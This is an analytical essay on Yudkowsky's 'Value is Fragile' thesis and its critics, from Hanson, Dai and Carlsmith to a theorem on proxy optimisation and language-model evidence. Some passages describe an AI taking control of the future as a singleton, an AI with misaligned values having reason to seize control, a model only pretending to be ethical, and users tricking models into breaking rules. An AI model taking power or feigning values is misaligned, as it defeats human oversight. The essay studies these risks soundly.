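Another of the minds wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, met the perfect lover or helped a friend, without having done any of these things. Yudkowsky compared it to an experience machine, an imagined device that gives its user any experience they like. Premise 4 is plausible here because producing the feeling of a discovery is usually easier than making one. Premise 6 is less secure. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who discusses these examples in *An even deeper atheism*, has friends who would accept a future of endless repetition or of experience machines. He points out that such people would be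 much like paperclip maximisers by Yudkowsky's standard.

The last mind has every human value except the value of experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Far more people would agree that this future is empty, so premise 6 is most convincing here. Premise 4 is open to doubt, because any sufficiently capable mind might need consciousness, in which case the machine would have it anyway. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not quite know whether such a mind was possible and that consciousness still confused him.

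Sympathy, which had come first on his list eleven days earlier, is not among the three examples.

### How likely is a fatal omission?

Yudkowsky wrote that "not every single blow will shatter all value", but that more than one possible loss would. This makes premise 5 important, because a machine with imperfect values might lack only things that people could do without. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the point that the changes in Yudkowsky's examples are very specific.

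Suppose there are 100 human values and three of them are essential. If a machine lacks one value at random, the chance that it lacks an essential one is 3%. If it lacks five, the chance that at least one is essential is about 14%, and if it lacks fifty, about 88%. Yudkowsky expected a dull and pointless future "with very high probability". For that to follow, the machine must either lack many human values or be especially likely to lack the essential ones.

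He did have a reason to expect the second. People often forget to mention the values they rely on most. Someone describing a good life, for example, is unlikely to add that a conscious being should be living it. This is a good reason to distrust a list of values written by people, but a weaker reason to distrust a machine that learns from how people behave, because people act on values they never think to state.

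### Three claims that are often run together

Yudkowsky had defended premise 1, that values are complex, in the 2007 posts. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a later reference page on AI alignment, adds that most strings of 1,000 bytes cannot be compressed much, so attempts to compress human values will probably fail too. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because evolution did not produce human values by drawing at random from all possible strings.

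The claim that a near miss is worth almost nothing is a different one, and it depends on premises 4 and 6. In Arbital's example, a machine with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness may produce 0% of the value rather than 95%. This is plausible if the missing 50 bytes require somebody to be conscious, but if they describe how much people like spicy food, the machine would lose very little. Complexity is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of fragility, since the phone number is short but fragile and the photograph is long but robust.

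People also say that an AI will not have human values unless someone puts them there. This is premise 2 applied to machines, and it could be true even if values were simple and robust. Arbital's example is a machine that maximises diamonds. If a good goal were hardly more complicated to specify than maximising diamonds, people would still have to specify it, but that might not be especially hard.

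Premise 2 is only about the values a mind would arrive at by being intelligent. "Magical Categories" is about whether training on examples would put human values into a machine, and that question bears on premise 5. If training gave machines a good grasp of human values and a motivation to act on them, premise 5 would be in doubt, but getting those values slightly wrong could still be as bad as Yudkowsky thought.

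### The reply to the cosmopolitan

Yudkowsky imagined an opponent who would welcome a galaxy full of agents nothing like us, each deeply interested in its own goals, and who thought it bigoted to insist on human values. He had some sympathy with this view. As a child he had read science fiction in which the villains enslave aliens for looking different, and he had once agreed with the moral of those stories.

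Yudkowsky replied that he had no objection to strange beings with pleasures and projects he could never understand, and that he expected them if things went well. But the wish for a varied and surprising universe, he argued, is itself a human value, and only some humans have it. A paperclip maximiser does not have it, and would not leave room for variety unless variety produced more clips. The opponent imagines alien civilisations of conscious beings who learn, choose and enjoy their lives, and so has kept many human standards without noticing. Yudkowsky also did not want to freeze the values of 2009. He thought that people could improve on them, but only by using some standard of improvement, and that such a standard exists in "our brains, and our brains alone."

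This is a good answer to anyone who would be sorry to see the universe turned into paperclips. It will not persuade someone who thinks it good for any goal to succeed, though few cosmopolitans would go that far. A harder case for Yudkowsky comes from his own posts. In "In Praise of Boredom" he allowed that aliens might evolve sympathy, boredom and consciousness independently, and in "Sympathetic Minds" he thought it possible that a significant fraction of evolved species feel sympathy. Their civilisations would have inherited nothing from humans, yet by his own account they could be worth befriending. So his thesis is too strong if it covers every possible future. The value of a future depends on how closely its minds' values resemble human ones, and inheritance is one way to get that resemblance. The case for relying on inheritance is stronger with machines, since they do not evolve in families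 and tribes where caring about others is an advantage.

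## What did the blog's readers object, and how did the blog format shape the argument?

"Value is Fragile" depends on more than a year of earlier posts. Hanson, the blog's editor, commented that he had read and considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with "this his grand conclusion". He asked whether the universe had been very lucky to produce human-like values, or whether good values had become unlikely only in the stage after ours.

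One objection was that if good values are a tiny target and nothing steers a mind towards them, blind evolution should have missed them too. Yudkowsky replied that he had covered this in "The Gift We Give To Tomorrow", where he described human values as a "moral miracle" that isn't really a miracle. People admire the path evolution took because they judge it by the values it gave them. This is a good answer about the past, since there was no target to miss until there were people who cared about something. It doesn't address whether the next minds will miss the target, which depends on how people make them.

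### Would other minds share some human values?

A reader called Ian C. argued that anything that evolves can be destroyed, so it must have come to value protecting itself. He thought our "provincial little values" might be common on many planets, even if someone could design a machine that wanted only paperclips.

Yudkowsky replied with rough estimates. He thought an evolved alien species would very probably have something like pleasure and pain, because learning from reward and punishment evolves more easily than planning towards goals. He rated the chance of a human kind of boredom as medium and of a sense of humour as low. For a paperclip maximiser that people had built carelessly, or that had arisen from self-improving code, he rated pleasure and pain as medium and the other two as low. Tim Tyler, a critic who commented repeatedly, complained that Yudkowsky had given too little argument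 for the estimates, and he could not see why humour mattered.

The estimates support Ian C. about aliens and Yudkowsky about machines. They are also hard to reconcile with the post's claim about "any Future" that does not inherit human morals. A reader named Zack later made this objection using Yudkowsky's story "Three Worlds Collide", in which humans care what happens to alien children. Another reader answered that the aliens stood for human differences of opinion. Zack then switched to the example of octopuses, whose lives meant less to him than human lives but more than paperclips. Someone else replied that if humans died out and octopuses built a civilisation with art and science, that future would still contain nothing of value because no humans would be there to value it, a view that few people would hold and that Yudkowsky did not.

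Tyler's main objection was that human values are not worth preserving in detail. He compared them to the roughly 8,000 components that Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, used to judge positions. If the engineers had lost them all, they could have worked out new ones from one short goal, winning at chess. The new components might have been different, but the machine could have played just as well. Tyler thought human values were likewise implementation details, and that insisting on keeping them would hold back whatever came next.

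Another reader asked Tyler to imagine a Deep Blue that took joy in using those 8,000 parts whether or not it won. Such a machine would have no reason to care that its programmers had wanted it to win. This reply is right about anything people want for its own sake. People who use contraception, for example, are not mistaken about their goals just because evolution favoured reproduction. Tyler's comparison holds only for instrumental values, which people will happily exchange for something that works better.

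His complaint that Yudkowsky had not defined "dull" was stronger. To say what most possible minds would do, you need a way of counting minds, and different ways can give different answers. A second reader suggested giving more weight to minds that win in competition. Yudkowsky never supplied a way of counting minds. Even if he had, the count would not show how likely people are to build a bad machine, because engineers do not pick designs at random.

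Tyler also thought a paperclip maximiser would be interesting, since it would have to master fusion, space travel and the dismantling of planets. But nobody would be left to watch it, and a process can be interesting without being good.

### Wei Dai's list

The computer engineer Wei Dai sorted human values by the kind of mind likely to have them.

| Kind of mind | Values it would probably have |
|---|---|
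| Any intelligent being or optimising process | Power, resources |
| About as much brainpower as a human | Boredom, knowledge |
| Competing under evolution | Reproduction, survival, family or tribe |
| Competing, and unable to copy itself | Individual identity, fear of death |
| Competing, and unable to trigger its own pleasure at will | Pleasure, pain |
| Reproducing sexually | Beauty, status, sex |
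| Intelligent and reproducing sexually | Music, art, literature, humour |
| Intelligent, but unable to prove its beliefs directly | Honesty, reputation, piety |
| Shaped by one particular environment | Tastes for salt and sugar |
| Shaped by chance | Mozart, particular religions |

Dai expected only the first row to survive without special effort if one machine came to dominate the future, but he thought many more values would survive naturally in other futures. A reader objected that this missed the post's point, because losing a single critical value could ruin everything however many others remained. The reader admitted that there might not be any such values.

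The list is less reassuring than it seems. Dai explained that when a mind with roughly human brainpower repeats the same action, it has usually got stuck. A much more capable machine might not need boredom to keep it from getting stuck. The list also omits consciousness, the value whose loss most people would find disastrous.

Dai also doubted that anyone could write human values down as a utility function. He described a program that chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. If it were maximising a utility function over those three things, we would need

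U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A)

which is impossible. Tyler answered that the function could take account of the choices on offer, so that it gave a high number to "A when the alternative is B". Dai thought this missed the entire point of expected utility theory. Tyler's method can make any behaviour at all count as maximising something, so knowing that an agent maximises utility would no longer tell you what it will do.

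This matters for the fragility argument, which is about a machine that pushes hard towards one kind of outcome. Humans are maximisers in Tyler's loose sense, yet they don't fill the world with one thing. In the stricter sense, people are not maximisers, and Dai saw no principled way to derive a utility function from their inconsistent preferences. He asked what could justify giving a machine permanent power over everyone on the basis of an arbitrarily derived function. The only argument he knew was that every other course led to a worthless future, and he said many readers were not convinced. He also saw no reason to fix a taste for salt in the machine's goals for ever.

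### One winner or many?

Another reader agreed that a machine relentlessly pursuing a badly chosen goal would make the universe dull, but argued that this would happen only if the machine became and remained a singleton, a single decision-maker with no effective rival. Competing minds would have to respond to each other, which would make the result more complex.

Yudkowsky and Hanson had already argued at length about whether a singleton was likely. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their late 2008 dispute over whether an AI could go "foom", meaning improve its own abilities so fast that it left everyone else behind. James Miller and Carl Shulman contributed guest posts.

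Hanson opened on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has a set of tools good for improving one another and plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly "take over the world". Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. By his count, at most three such bursts of mutual improvement had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

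Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if a small group with the right ideas could pull far ahead, this one should have, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. He argued that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also thought leaders had gained less of an advantage in the transitions to farming and industry than in earlier ones, mainly because information leaked to their competitors.

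Yudkowsky pointed to human brains, which did take over. He thought they differed from Engelbart's tools in how strongly early gains led to further gains, and in how quickly a competitor's output fed into its own improvement. Engelbart's tools helped his staff but did not rewrite their brains. An AI that could redesign itself would be closer to the loop Yudkowsky had in mind. Hanson answered that he did not see why AIs would have more of this cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

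Engelbart is only one case, and the two men chose different precedents, so the history did not settle the matter. They debated it again in person in 2011. The answer determines how much depends on any one machine. Suppose each AI has an 88% chance of lacking some essential value. If one AI controls the future, there is an 88% chance that the future is worthless. If ten AIs share it equally and their faults are independent, the chance that all ten lack something essential is 0.88¹⁰, or about 28%. The expected good share of the future is 12% in both cases, but a total loss is much less likely with ten AIs.

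This protection disappears if all ten AIs have the same fault, perhaps because their makers used the same methods. Competition can also destroy value directly. Yudkowsky argued elsewhere that rivals able to attack each other would spend vast resources on defence and race to use up whatever nobody owned. Dai's list suggests that such a race would be more likely to favour survival and reproduction than music. So Hanson's view weakens the argument that one small error ruins everything, but it doesn't show that a future with many AIs would be good. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, from December 2025, Millidge called the case of many AIs in some sort of equilibrium "AI polytheism" and thought it was still underexplored.

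### What the readers believed

LessWrong surveyed its readers in 2009, and 166 people answered. According to *Survey Results*, 114 of them had an opinion on the Singularity, the expected upheaval when machines become smarter than people. Of these, 85 (74.6%) preferred Yudkowsky's version and 29 preferred Hanson's.

The question was about the Singularity, so someone could side with Yudkowsky on how fast AI would improve and still reject his claim about values. The respondents had stayed on a site that Yudkowsky founded, and they had read slightly more of his posts than of Hanson's. Suppose his posts persuaded half of the people who tried them, and those he persuaded were three times as likely to stay as the rest. A survey of those who stayed would then show 75% on his side, almost exactly the figure here.

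In a survey of fans, people who had read more of both bloggers were more likely to believe in two unusual ideas that Overcoming Bias had defended, one of them cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. The posts may have changed their minds, or people who already liked such ideas may have read more. Hanson asked on another occasion why most academic experts in the relevant fields did not agree after considering the main arguments, a question that could not be settled by surveying fans.

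### What serial posts gained and cost

Yudkowsky wrote that he might set out the whole argument "some other week", so until then critics had no agreed list of premises to attack. Hanson did not say which step he rejected, and Yudkowsky replied by referring him to four earlier posts, though Hanson had just said he had read them all. Near the end of their 2008 debate, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky had already suspected that Hanson had not read all the posts explaining how his proposed "Friendly AI" would work. When there are hundreds of posts, it is always possible that a critic disagrees because he missed some of them, and considering that possibility can delay finding the actual reason.

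A long argument is also hard to assign a probability to. If it needs ten independent steps and each is 90% likely to be right, the whole argument has only a 35% chance of being right. Yudkowsky told a reader named Pearson that his own posts did not form that kind of chain. He compared writing them to explaining why a random lottery ticket won't win to someone who keeps thinking of new reasons why it will. In both cases, the main point is simple and most of the effort goes into answering the excuses.

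The lottery comparison fits the claim that a mind picked at random would not share human values. But many lotteries pay smaller prizes for getting most of the numbers right, while the fragility claim is that getting most human values right would not secure even a partly good outcome. Supporting that claim requires the separate argument about minds missing one value.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had the same trouble with the institute's wider case that advanced AI was extremely dangerous. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics and had not found a clear logical argument. Anyone who wanted one had to construct it. This is a fair complaint, and it points to a practical problem, because defenders can always tell a critic that he has constructed the wrong argument.

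Readers disagreed about what the thesis was. One took it to mean only that the outcomes humans value are a small region in a very large space. Another replied that this would be uninteresting, and that people usually meant that getting AI right was difficult. Meanwhile, the title became shorthand for the argument. Someone who had spent a year at SIAI called "value is fragile" one of its basic arguments, and another commenter pointed out that the post begins by calling its thesis the statement that relies on more of Yudkowsky's earlier posts than any other.

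A referee would probably have asked Yudkowsky to define "dull" and number his premises. But referees' reports usually stay private, and anyone can still read the comments Hanson, Tyler and Dai left under the post. Their questions also led Yudkowsky to give estimates about aliens that make his position clearer than the post does. Readers could also publish their own corrections. The LessWrong post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* accepts that values are complex but warns against assuming that they must lead to a complex future.

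Bloggers could also improve a post after publishing it. During the 2008 debate, Hanson listed factors that might let one competitor dominate the rest and asked readers for more. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was using "unfriendly" to mean dominant, while he himself used the word to describe a machine's values and behaviour. During the same discussion, Hanson reworded the sentence and added many of the factors Yudkowsky suggested. The book prints the revised post, so readers can see what changed in that sentence only because Yudkowsky's comment quotes the old version. When Yudkowsky added a preface to "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" in 2024, he left the old text in place, which makes the change easier to follow.

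### The paper and the book

By 2011, outsiders were asking for more formal work. In an interview, Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked whether SIAI had produced specific papers or tools that would help make AI safe (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said that he knew little of its research output and that its most important contribution was pointing out the problem at all.

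Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, gave a six-page version of the argument at a conference on artificial general intelligence. It was much shorter than the version on the institute's website, "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures". The conference accepted just over half of its 103 submissions, 28 as full papers and 26 as short ones, according to the catalogue entry for another paper there, Dewey (2011), *Learning what to value*.

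The short paper starts from the specific problem of ensuring that a self-improving AI leads to a good outcome. According to its abstract, the problem is solvable, "but not simply or trivially so", and a wise strategy would be for the AI to learn human values in detail and inherit from them. This is more modest than the blog's claim that any future without such inheritance would be almost worthless, though the longer version's title keeps the word "required".

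The paper also connects the argument to published work. Its nine references include Hibbard's proposal, a paper by Steve Omohundro on the drives that most advanced AIs would share, and an ethics textbook by the philosopher William Frankena. They don't include the posts on Overcoming Bias, so readers can't use them to trace the argument back to its first version.

In the LessWrong thread *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, one commenter called the longer version mostly things they had heard before, though useful to have in one place. Commenters also resumed the old dispute about boredom. A critic said that efficient machines would show boredom while they still had a lot to explore, and someone asked whether that was like saying they would feel hunger whenever they needed to eat. After two years of comments, readers had not settled whether boredom as a means could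 substitute for boredom as an end.

The 2015 book reordered the posts but kept them as separate essays. In its part on value theory, "Value is Fragile" is number 279 and the older dialogue "The Gift We Give to Tomorrow" is number 280, so the dialogue now follows the conclusion it was meant to support. The book also leaves out the comments, so its readers do not see Hanson's disagreement or Dai's list beside the argument.

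Summaries also changed the claim. The notes in *Rationality Reading Group*, which LessWrong readers used to work through the book, say that there are "a lot of things" whose omission would leave the future dull or empty, a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's "more than one".

Arbital's later restatement is more careful about the complexity claim. It says that a one-page computer program could not encode Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, but that nobody can establish this definitely without first settling what it means for something to be good.

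## Has the fragility argument held up?

Yudkowsky defended the fragility claim by describing imagined minds, and he did not say how hard a mind would have to pursue slightly wrong values before it ruined the future. Later writers tried to make the claim more precise. Some of them also looked for evidence in language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can now discuss moral questions sensibly. This evidence is mostly about how machines come to have values, and much less about whether slightly wrong values would lead to disaster.

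### Near misses under extreme optimisation

In 2024, Carlsmith gave a general definition of fragility using two agents, A and B, whose values would differ slightly after careful reflection. By this definition, value is fragile if a future shaped very intensely to suit A's values will, by default, be worth little by B's.

The definition covers only the differences that remain after reflection. Two people who disagree now might agree after enough reflection, and then fragility would do them no harm. They might also start close together and end up further apart. The definition is also symmetric, so if people would find an AI's ideal future worthless, the AI would find theirs worthless too, which gives it a reason to take control.

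The main argument for fragility in this sense is known as extremal Goodhart. It is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. As Carlsmith explains it, a proxy may correlate with what people really want in familiar situations, but a powerful optimiser searches a far larger range of possibilities and may find the highest score where that correlation no longer holds. The score is then no evidence of the outcome's real worth, so the outcome should be expected to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter.

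Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, but after that one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Similarly, a utilitarian and a religious believer agree that you should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But with unlimited power, the utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the believer might have everyone sing hymns inside giant cubes of semi-precious stone.

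Carlsmith does not think the argument is airtight, and its last step is the most doubtful. Suppose an AI values happiness and friendship but not beauty. Its favourite future would still contain much happiness and friendship, unlike a random arrangement of matter. Whether people would call that future worthless depends on how much happiness and friendship are worth without beauty.

A powerful AI also might not go to extremes. Carlsmith describes one that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong ideas of all three. In ordinary work it would behave much like an AI with the right ideas, and the difference might become serious only when it considered very unusual actions. Another AI might get 99% of what it wants from few resources, so it would have little to gain from taking the rest. The paperclip maximiser is a poor guide to such cases, because it always wants more and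 its values are nothing like ours.

### Would people be safe from one another?

Extremal Goodhart could apply to humans as well as machines. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Carlsmith writes that with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would aim for bliss and the negative utilitarians for nothingness, though they may read the same blogs and think in much the same way. Even the classical utilitarians might split over the exact definition of the best pleasure, and each faction would then be a paperclip maximiser by the others' standards.

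If you take this reasoning far enough, you can't trust anyone else with the future, or even yourself next year, since reading a book or falling in love might change your values slightly. Carlsmith presents this as a view nobody should want to hold, and he thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. He argues that anyone who rejects the reasoning for humans needs a reason that doesn't also apply to AIs.

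Carlsmith looks for a difference between AIs and people in MIRI's account of how AIs will go wrong. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, expects the first artificial minds to have many conflicting drives, and their goals to depend on exactly how they resolve the conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that failed predictions correct a mind's false beliefs but not its bad goals. Carlsmith replies that both points apply to people too.

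The obvious answer is that people have similar bodies and brains and grow up in similar ways, so they may differ only in parts of their values that a good future can do without. This is plausible, but it implies that some near misses are harmless. How close an AI would have to come is an empirical question, and an AI that learned from human writing might be closer to human values than a paperclip maximiser. Anyone who thinks every near miss is fatal should worry as much about who controls an obedient AI as about whether it obeys, since people's values also differ from one another.

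### Grace's doubts

Katja Grace, one of Hanson's later co-bloggers, raised similar questions in her 2019 post "But exactly how complex and fragile?" She noted that the usual examples of fragility involve a person who forgets to write down something like boredom or consciousness, whereas machines that learn from examples make other kinds of mistakes. A person describing a face may forget to mention nostrils, but a machine trained on many pictures of faces will usually produce something very like a face. She guessed that errors in learned values would do much less harm.

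One commenter replied that "close" has no fixed meaning here, since two sets of values might look almost the same to a person and be far apart in the machine's representation of the world. Another suggested testing an image classifier by finding the picture it rates as most cat-like and checking whether it looks like a cat. Researchers had already searched for the images that activate a network most strongly and, without further constraints, got noise and meaningless patterns. So a network that recognises ordinary photographs well can go badly wrong at the extreme, as expected under extremal Goodhart. Defenders of machine learning answered that richer training data would give networks concepts closer to ours. That may be true, but the image a network rates highest is a much harder test of its concepts than a new photograph.

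Grace also doubted the assumption, built into the examples, that one AI takes over quickly and keeps its first values for ever. If AI gains influence slowly, people can correct it as they go, and the outcome depends on whether they correct it faster than its influence grows. She pointed out that the world is already full of companies and political processes whose aims do not match human values, and that laws and social pressure keep them partly in check. Even if people lost the ability to make corrections, the AI's values might by then be good enough to produce a wonderful future, though not the best one possible.

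This weakens the practical case for alarm more than it weakens the fragility claim, because an error that can be disastrous if left alone can be harmless if someone fixes it.

### A theorem about neglected values

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that, under certain conditions, leaving out part of what people value leads to disaster. In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, s₁ to s_L, one for each thing a person cares about. The state's worth to that person, U(s), rises whenever any of the numbers rises. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, and raising any number increases C. Each number sᵢ also has a minimum, bᵢ.

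The person gives a robot a proxy that counts only some of the L things. The robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy's score, and never stops or receives a new goal.

The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, everything the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum. Suppose something the proxy leaves out were still above its minimum. The robot could then lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise something the proxy counts, and get a higher score, so the world would not yet have reached its final state.

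This need not be a disaster, because the floor may be quite comfortable. The second theorem concerns how bad things can get. It assumes that for every level of worth u, however low, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact. This means roughly that if you go far enough in any direction, you reach a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. Then for any u and any proxy that leaves something out, the robot will eventually push worth down to u or below, provided the floor of a neglected thing is low enough. If the set is not compact for some u, this guarantee fails.

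A small case that meets the conditions is U = −e^(−x) − e^(−y), with x + y ≤ 1. Each further unit of x or y adds less to U than the one before, and very low values of either reduce U greatly. The best split is half each, which gives U = −1.21. A robot that counts only x lowers y to its minimum and uses everything this frees to increase x.

| Floor for y | Final x | Final worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1.37 |
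| −1 | 2 | −2.85 |
| −5 | 6 | −148.4 |

The robot makes the same mistake in every row, but the loss ranges from slight to enormous depending on how far y can fall. A large fall seems realistic for something like well-being, which can drop below zero into suffering, but less so for the variety of music in the world, which can only drop to zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a sufficient condition for compactness. Sensitivity, which they define as the extra value a person gets from a little more of something divided by the extra resources it takes, must fall towards zero as the amount grows. U and C must also each be a sum of separate terms, and each extra unit of anything must take at least some fixed minimum of resources. The requirement on sensitivity is plausible for many goods, since a tenth holiday in a year usually means less to someone than the first.

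The paper's example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. Total worth is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the system starts with 2 each of revenue and quality and 6 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. If it maximizes only revenue and quality, it ends with about 7.07 of each and no diversity or well-being, a total of 14.1. People are worse off than when they started, but they still have 71% of the best possible worth, far more than the "almost nothing" of *Value is Fragile*.

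The theorem supports the fragility claim in worlds where things left out of the robot's goal can become terrible. It assumes that the goal leaves something out, so it doesn't show how likely such an omission is.

The same model also has some ways out. If the robot must leave everything it doesn't understand as it found it, any rise in a suitable proxy is a real improvement. This is hard to arrange, because someone would have to stop the robot from affecting a long and unknown list of things. The alternative is to keep changing the proxy. At each step the person tells the robot to pursue whatever currently has the highest sensitivity, and changes the instruction before the neglected things have fallen too far. This works only if the robot wastes nothing, doesn't interfere with the updates and acts slowly compared with the person's reactions. The last condition is a precise mathematical version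 of Grace's question about the speed of correction.

### Can one value stand in for another?

In a simpler example, an AI divides one unit of resources between two good things, x and y, neither of which can fall below zero. If the AI counts only x, it sets x = 1 and y = 0. How much people lose depends on how the two things combine.

| Worth | Best possible | Worth when x = 1, y = 0 | Share kept |
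|---|---|---|---|
| √(xy) | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| √x + √y | 1.41 | 1 | 71% |
| x + y | 1 | 1 | 100% |

In the first row, each thing is useless without the other, like a left and a right shoe. In the middle row, more of x makes up for some of the missing y. In the last row, x and y are perfect substitutes, so ignoring y loses no worth. These figures assume that worth has a meaningful scale. Squaring the middle formula would leave the order of outcomes unchanged but reduce the share kept from 71% to 50%. We cannot tell which scale is right from a person's choices among guaranteed outcomes, but we can from their willingness to gamble.

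Having more values can make the loss of any one less serious, which the complexity claim might not lead you to expect. Suppose there are n values, worth is the sum of their square roots, and an AI ignores one and divides everything equally among the others. It achieves √((n − 1)/n) of the best possible worth, which is 71% with two values, 95% with ten and 99.5% with a hundred. If worth is instead the product of all the values, losing any one reduces worth to zero, and every additional value is one more thing to get wrong.

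Underweighting a value is also much less serious than leaving it out. In the first row's case, if the AI cares about both things but divides the resources 60 to 40 instead of equally, people keep 98% of the best possible worth. They keep 60% with a 90 to 10 division, and 20% even at 99 to 1. So if Grace is right that learned values are more likely to have the wrong proportions than to have gaps, near misses could be tolerable even where every value is essential.

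Real human values are probably a mixture of some that multiply each other and some that add. Consciousness, Yudkowsky's strongest example, seems to multiply the worth of almost everything else, while the worth of spicy food seems more to add to that of sweet food. He gave no argument that most human values are like consciousness.

### Do language models already have our values?

The question of whether machines will have gaps in their values became more practical once language models could answer ordinary moral questions. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that the models' success counted against MIRI's earlier views. He disputed the idea that it would be hard to specify human values, by which he meant producing something that people could consult to learn how good any outcome is. He did not accuse MIRI of thinking that a superintelligence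 would fail to understand people.

This is more than understanding, because an AI that understands your values may lie about them or say nothing. Barnett thought that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did it openly and about as well as an average person. It also did what people meant instead of what they literally asked for. He quoted Soares as evidence that MIRI had expected trouble here. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares also used a scene from *Fantasia*, which he called a fairly realistic depiction of AI, where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room.

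Barnett concluded that the complexity of value rules out only very naive plans, such as writing a complete utility function by hand. A machine can learn the complicated part from data, and a short instruction can then refer to what it has learned.

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the argument. He said that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was what the AI would want, as he had in his 2024 preface, and argued that the complexity of human values makes this harder because there is more to get right than a single bit of information.

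In a summary that Barnett accepted, another participant said Yudkowsky thinks human values are too small a target for an AI to hit by chance, while Barnett thinks "call GPT and ask it what's good" is now a very short description of that target. A critic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and have access to all its reasoning.

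The critic is right that a short description of human values does not make an AI act on them. But, as Barnett argues, describing those values used to be a separate problem, and their complexity is much less of an obstacle to describing them once a few words can point to what a model has learned.

Soares objected instead that a powerful optimiser would need to know what is worth pursuing without limit, and that people's answers to moral dilemmas don't contain this information. Small flaws in how a model represents human ethical reasoning could grow into large differences in its final goals. This reply depends on the fragility claim. Judgement as good as an ordinary person's may be enough if near misses are usually tolerable, but if they aren't, an ordinary person's own judgement isn't good enough either, which is Carlsmith's problem again.

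Participants also disagreed about whether GPT-4 was motivated by the values it described. One asked how anyone could know that a model only predicts human preferences rather than sharing them. Another, who broadly agreed with MIRI, granted that current models do care about people's preferences, but said the question was whether powerful models would do so robustly. His test was whether users could still trick a model into ignoring its rules when no outside filters stopped them. This is a better test than asking the model about ethics, because it measures how the model behaves when users try to make it break its rules.

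Barnett goes further in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, where he considers whether GPT-4 only pretends to be ethical. He finds this less likely than the simpler explanation that its good behaviour carries over from training to new situations. He accepts that this doesn't prove smarter-than-human AIs will be easy to align. His claim is mainly about whether training can give a machine human values, and experiments can test at least part of that.

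### Training one value at a time

AI companies now use ordinary language to describe the values they want their models to have. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, and Anthropic does it in a constitution for Claude. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Each of these would have been too vague as an instruction to the Outcome Pump. They are useful to a language model because it has already learned how people use the words. But a developer also needs to know what else changes when a model learns one of these values.

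Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied this with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They trained many separate copies of four base models, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, with each copy trained on a single value. One method used 4,000 pairs of responses and trained the model to prefer the response in each pair that better expressed the value. There was enough suitable data to do this for 49 of the values. The other method generated 5,000 prompts for each of the 66 values and trained the model on answers that expressed that value.

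They then tested the copies on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. For each pair of values, they measured how far training on the first had moved the model towards or away from the second. If a is the original score for the second value, between 0 and 1, and a′ is the score after training, the measure is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls

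Suppose a model originally acts on honesty 60% of the time. If training it on kindness raises this to 80%, the training has closed half of the gap to 100%, so G = 0.5. If the rate instead falls to 30%, the model has lost half of its original rate, so G = −0.5.

Liu and colleagues tried to predict these side effects before training. When they compared written descriptions of the values, their predictions barely correlated with the results (0.05). Comparing the model's internal activity as it acted on each value raised the correlation to as much as 0.45. Their method could not have scored above about 0.89 on average, because it assumes that kindness affects honesty as much as honesty affects kindness, which isn't quite true.

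So two values that sound alike in a document may have different effects on a model, and a developer won't foresee this even after reading the document carefully. That supports Yudkowsky's view that people cannot get the values they want just by naming them. It also gives some support to the complexity claim, since the values interact in ways that people can't infer from their short names.

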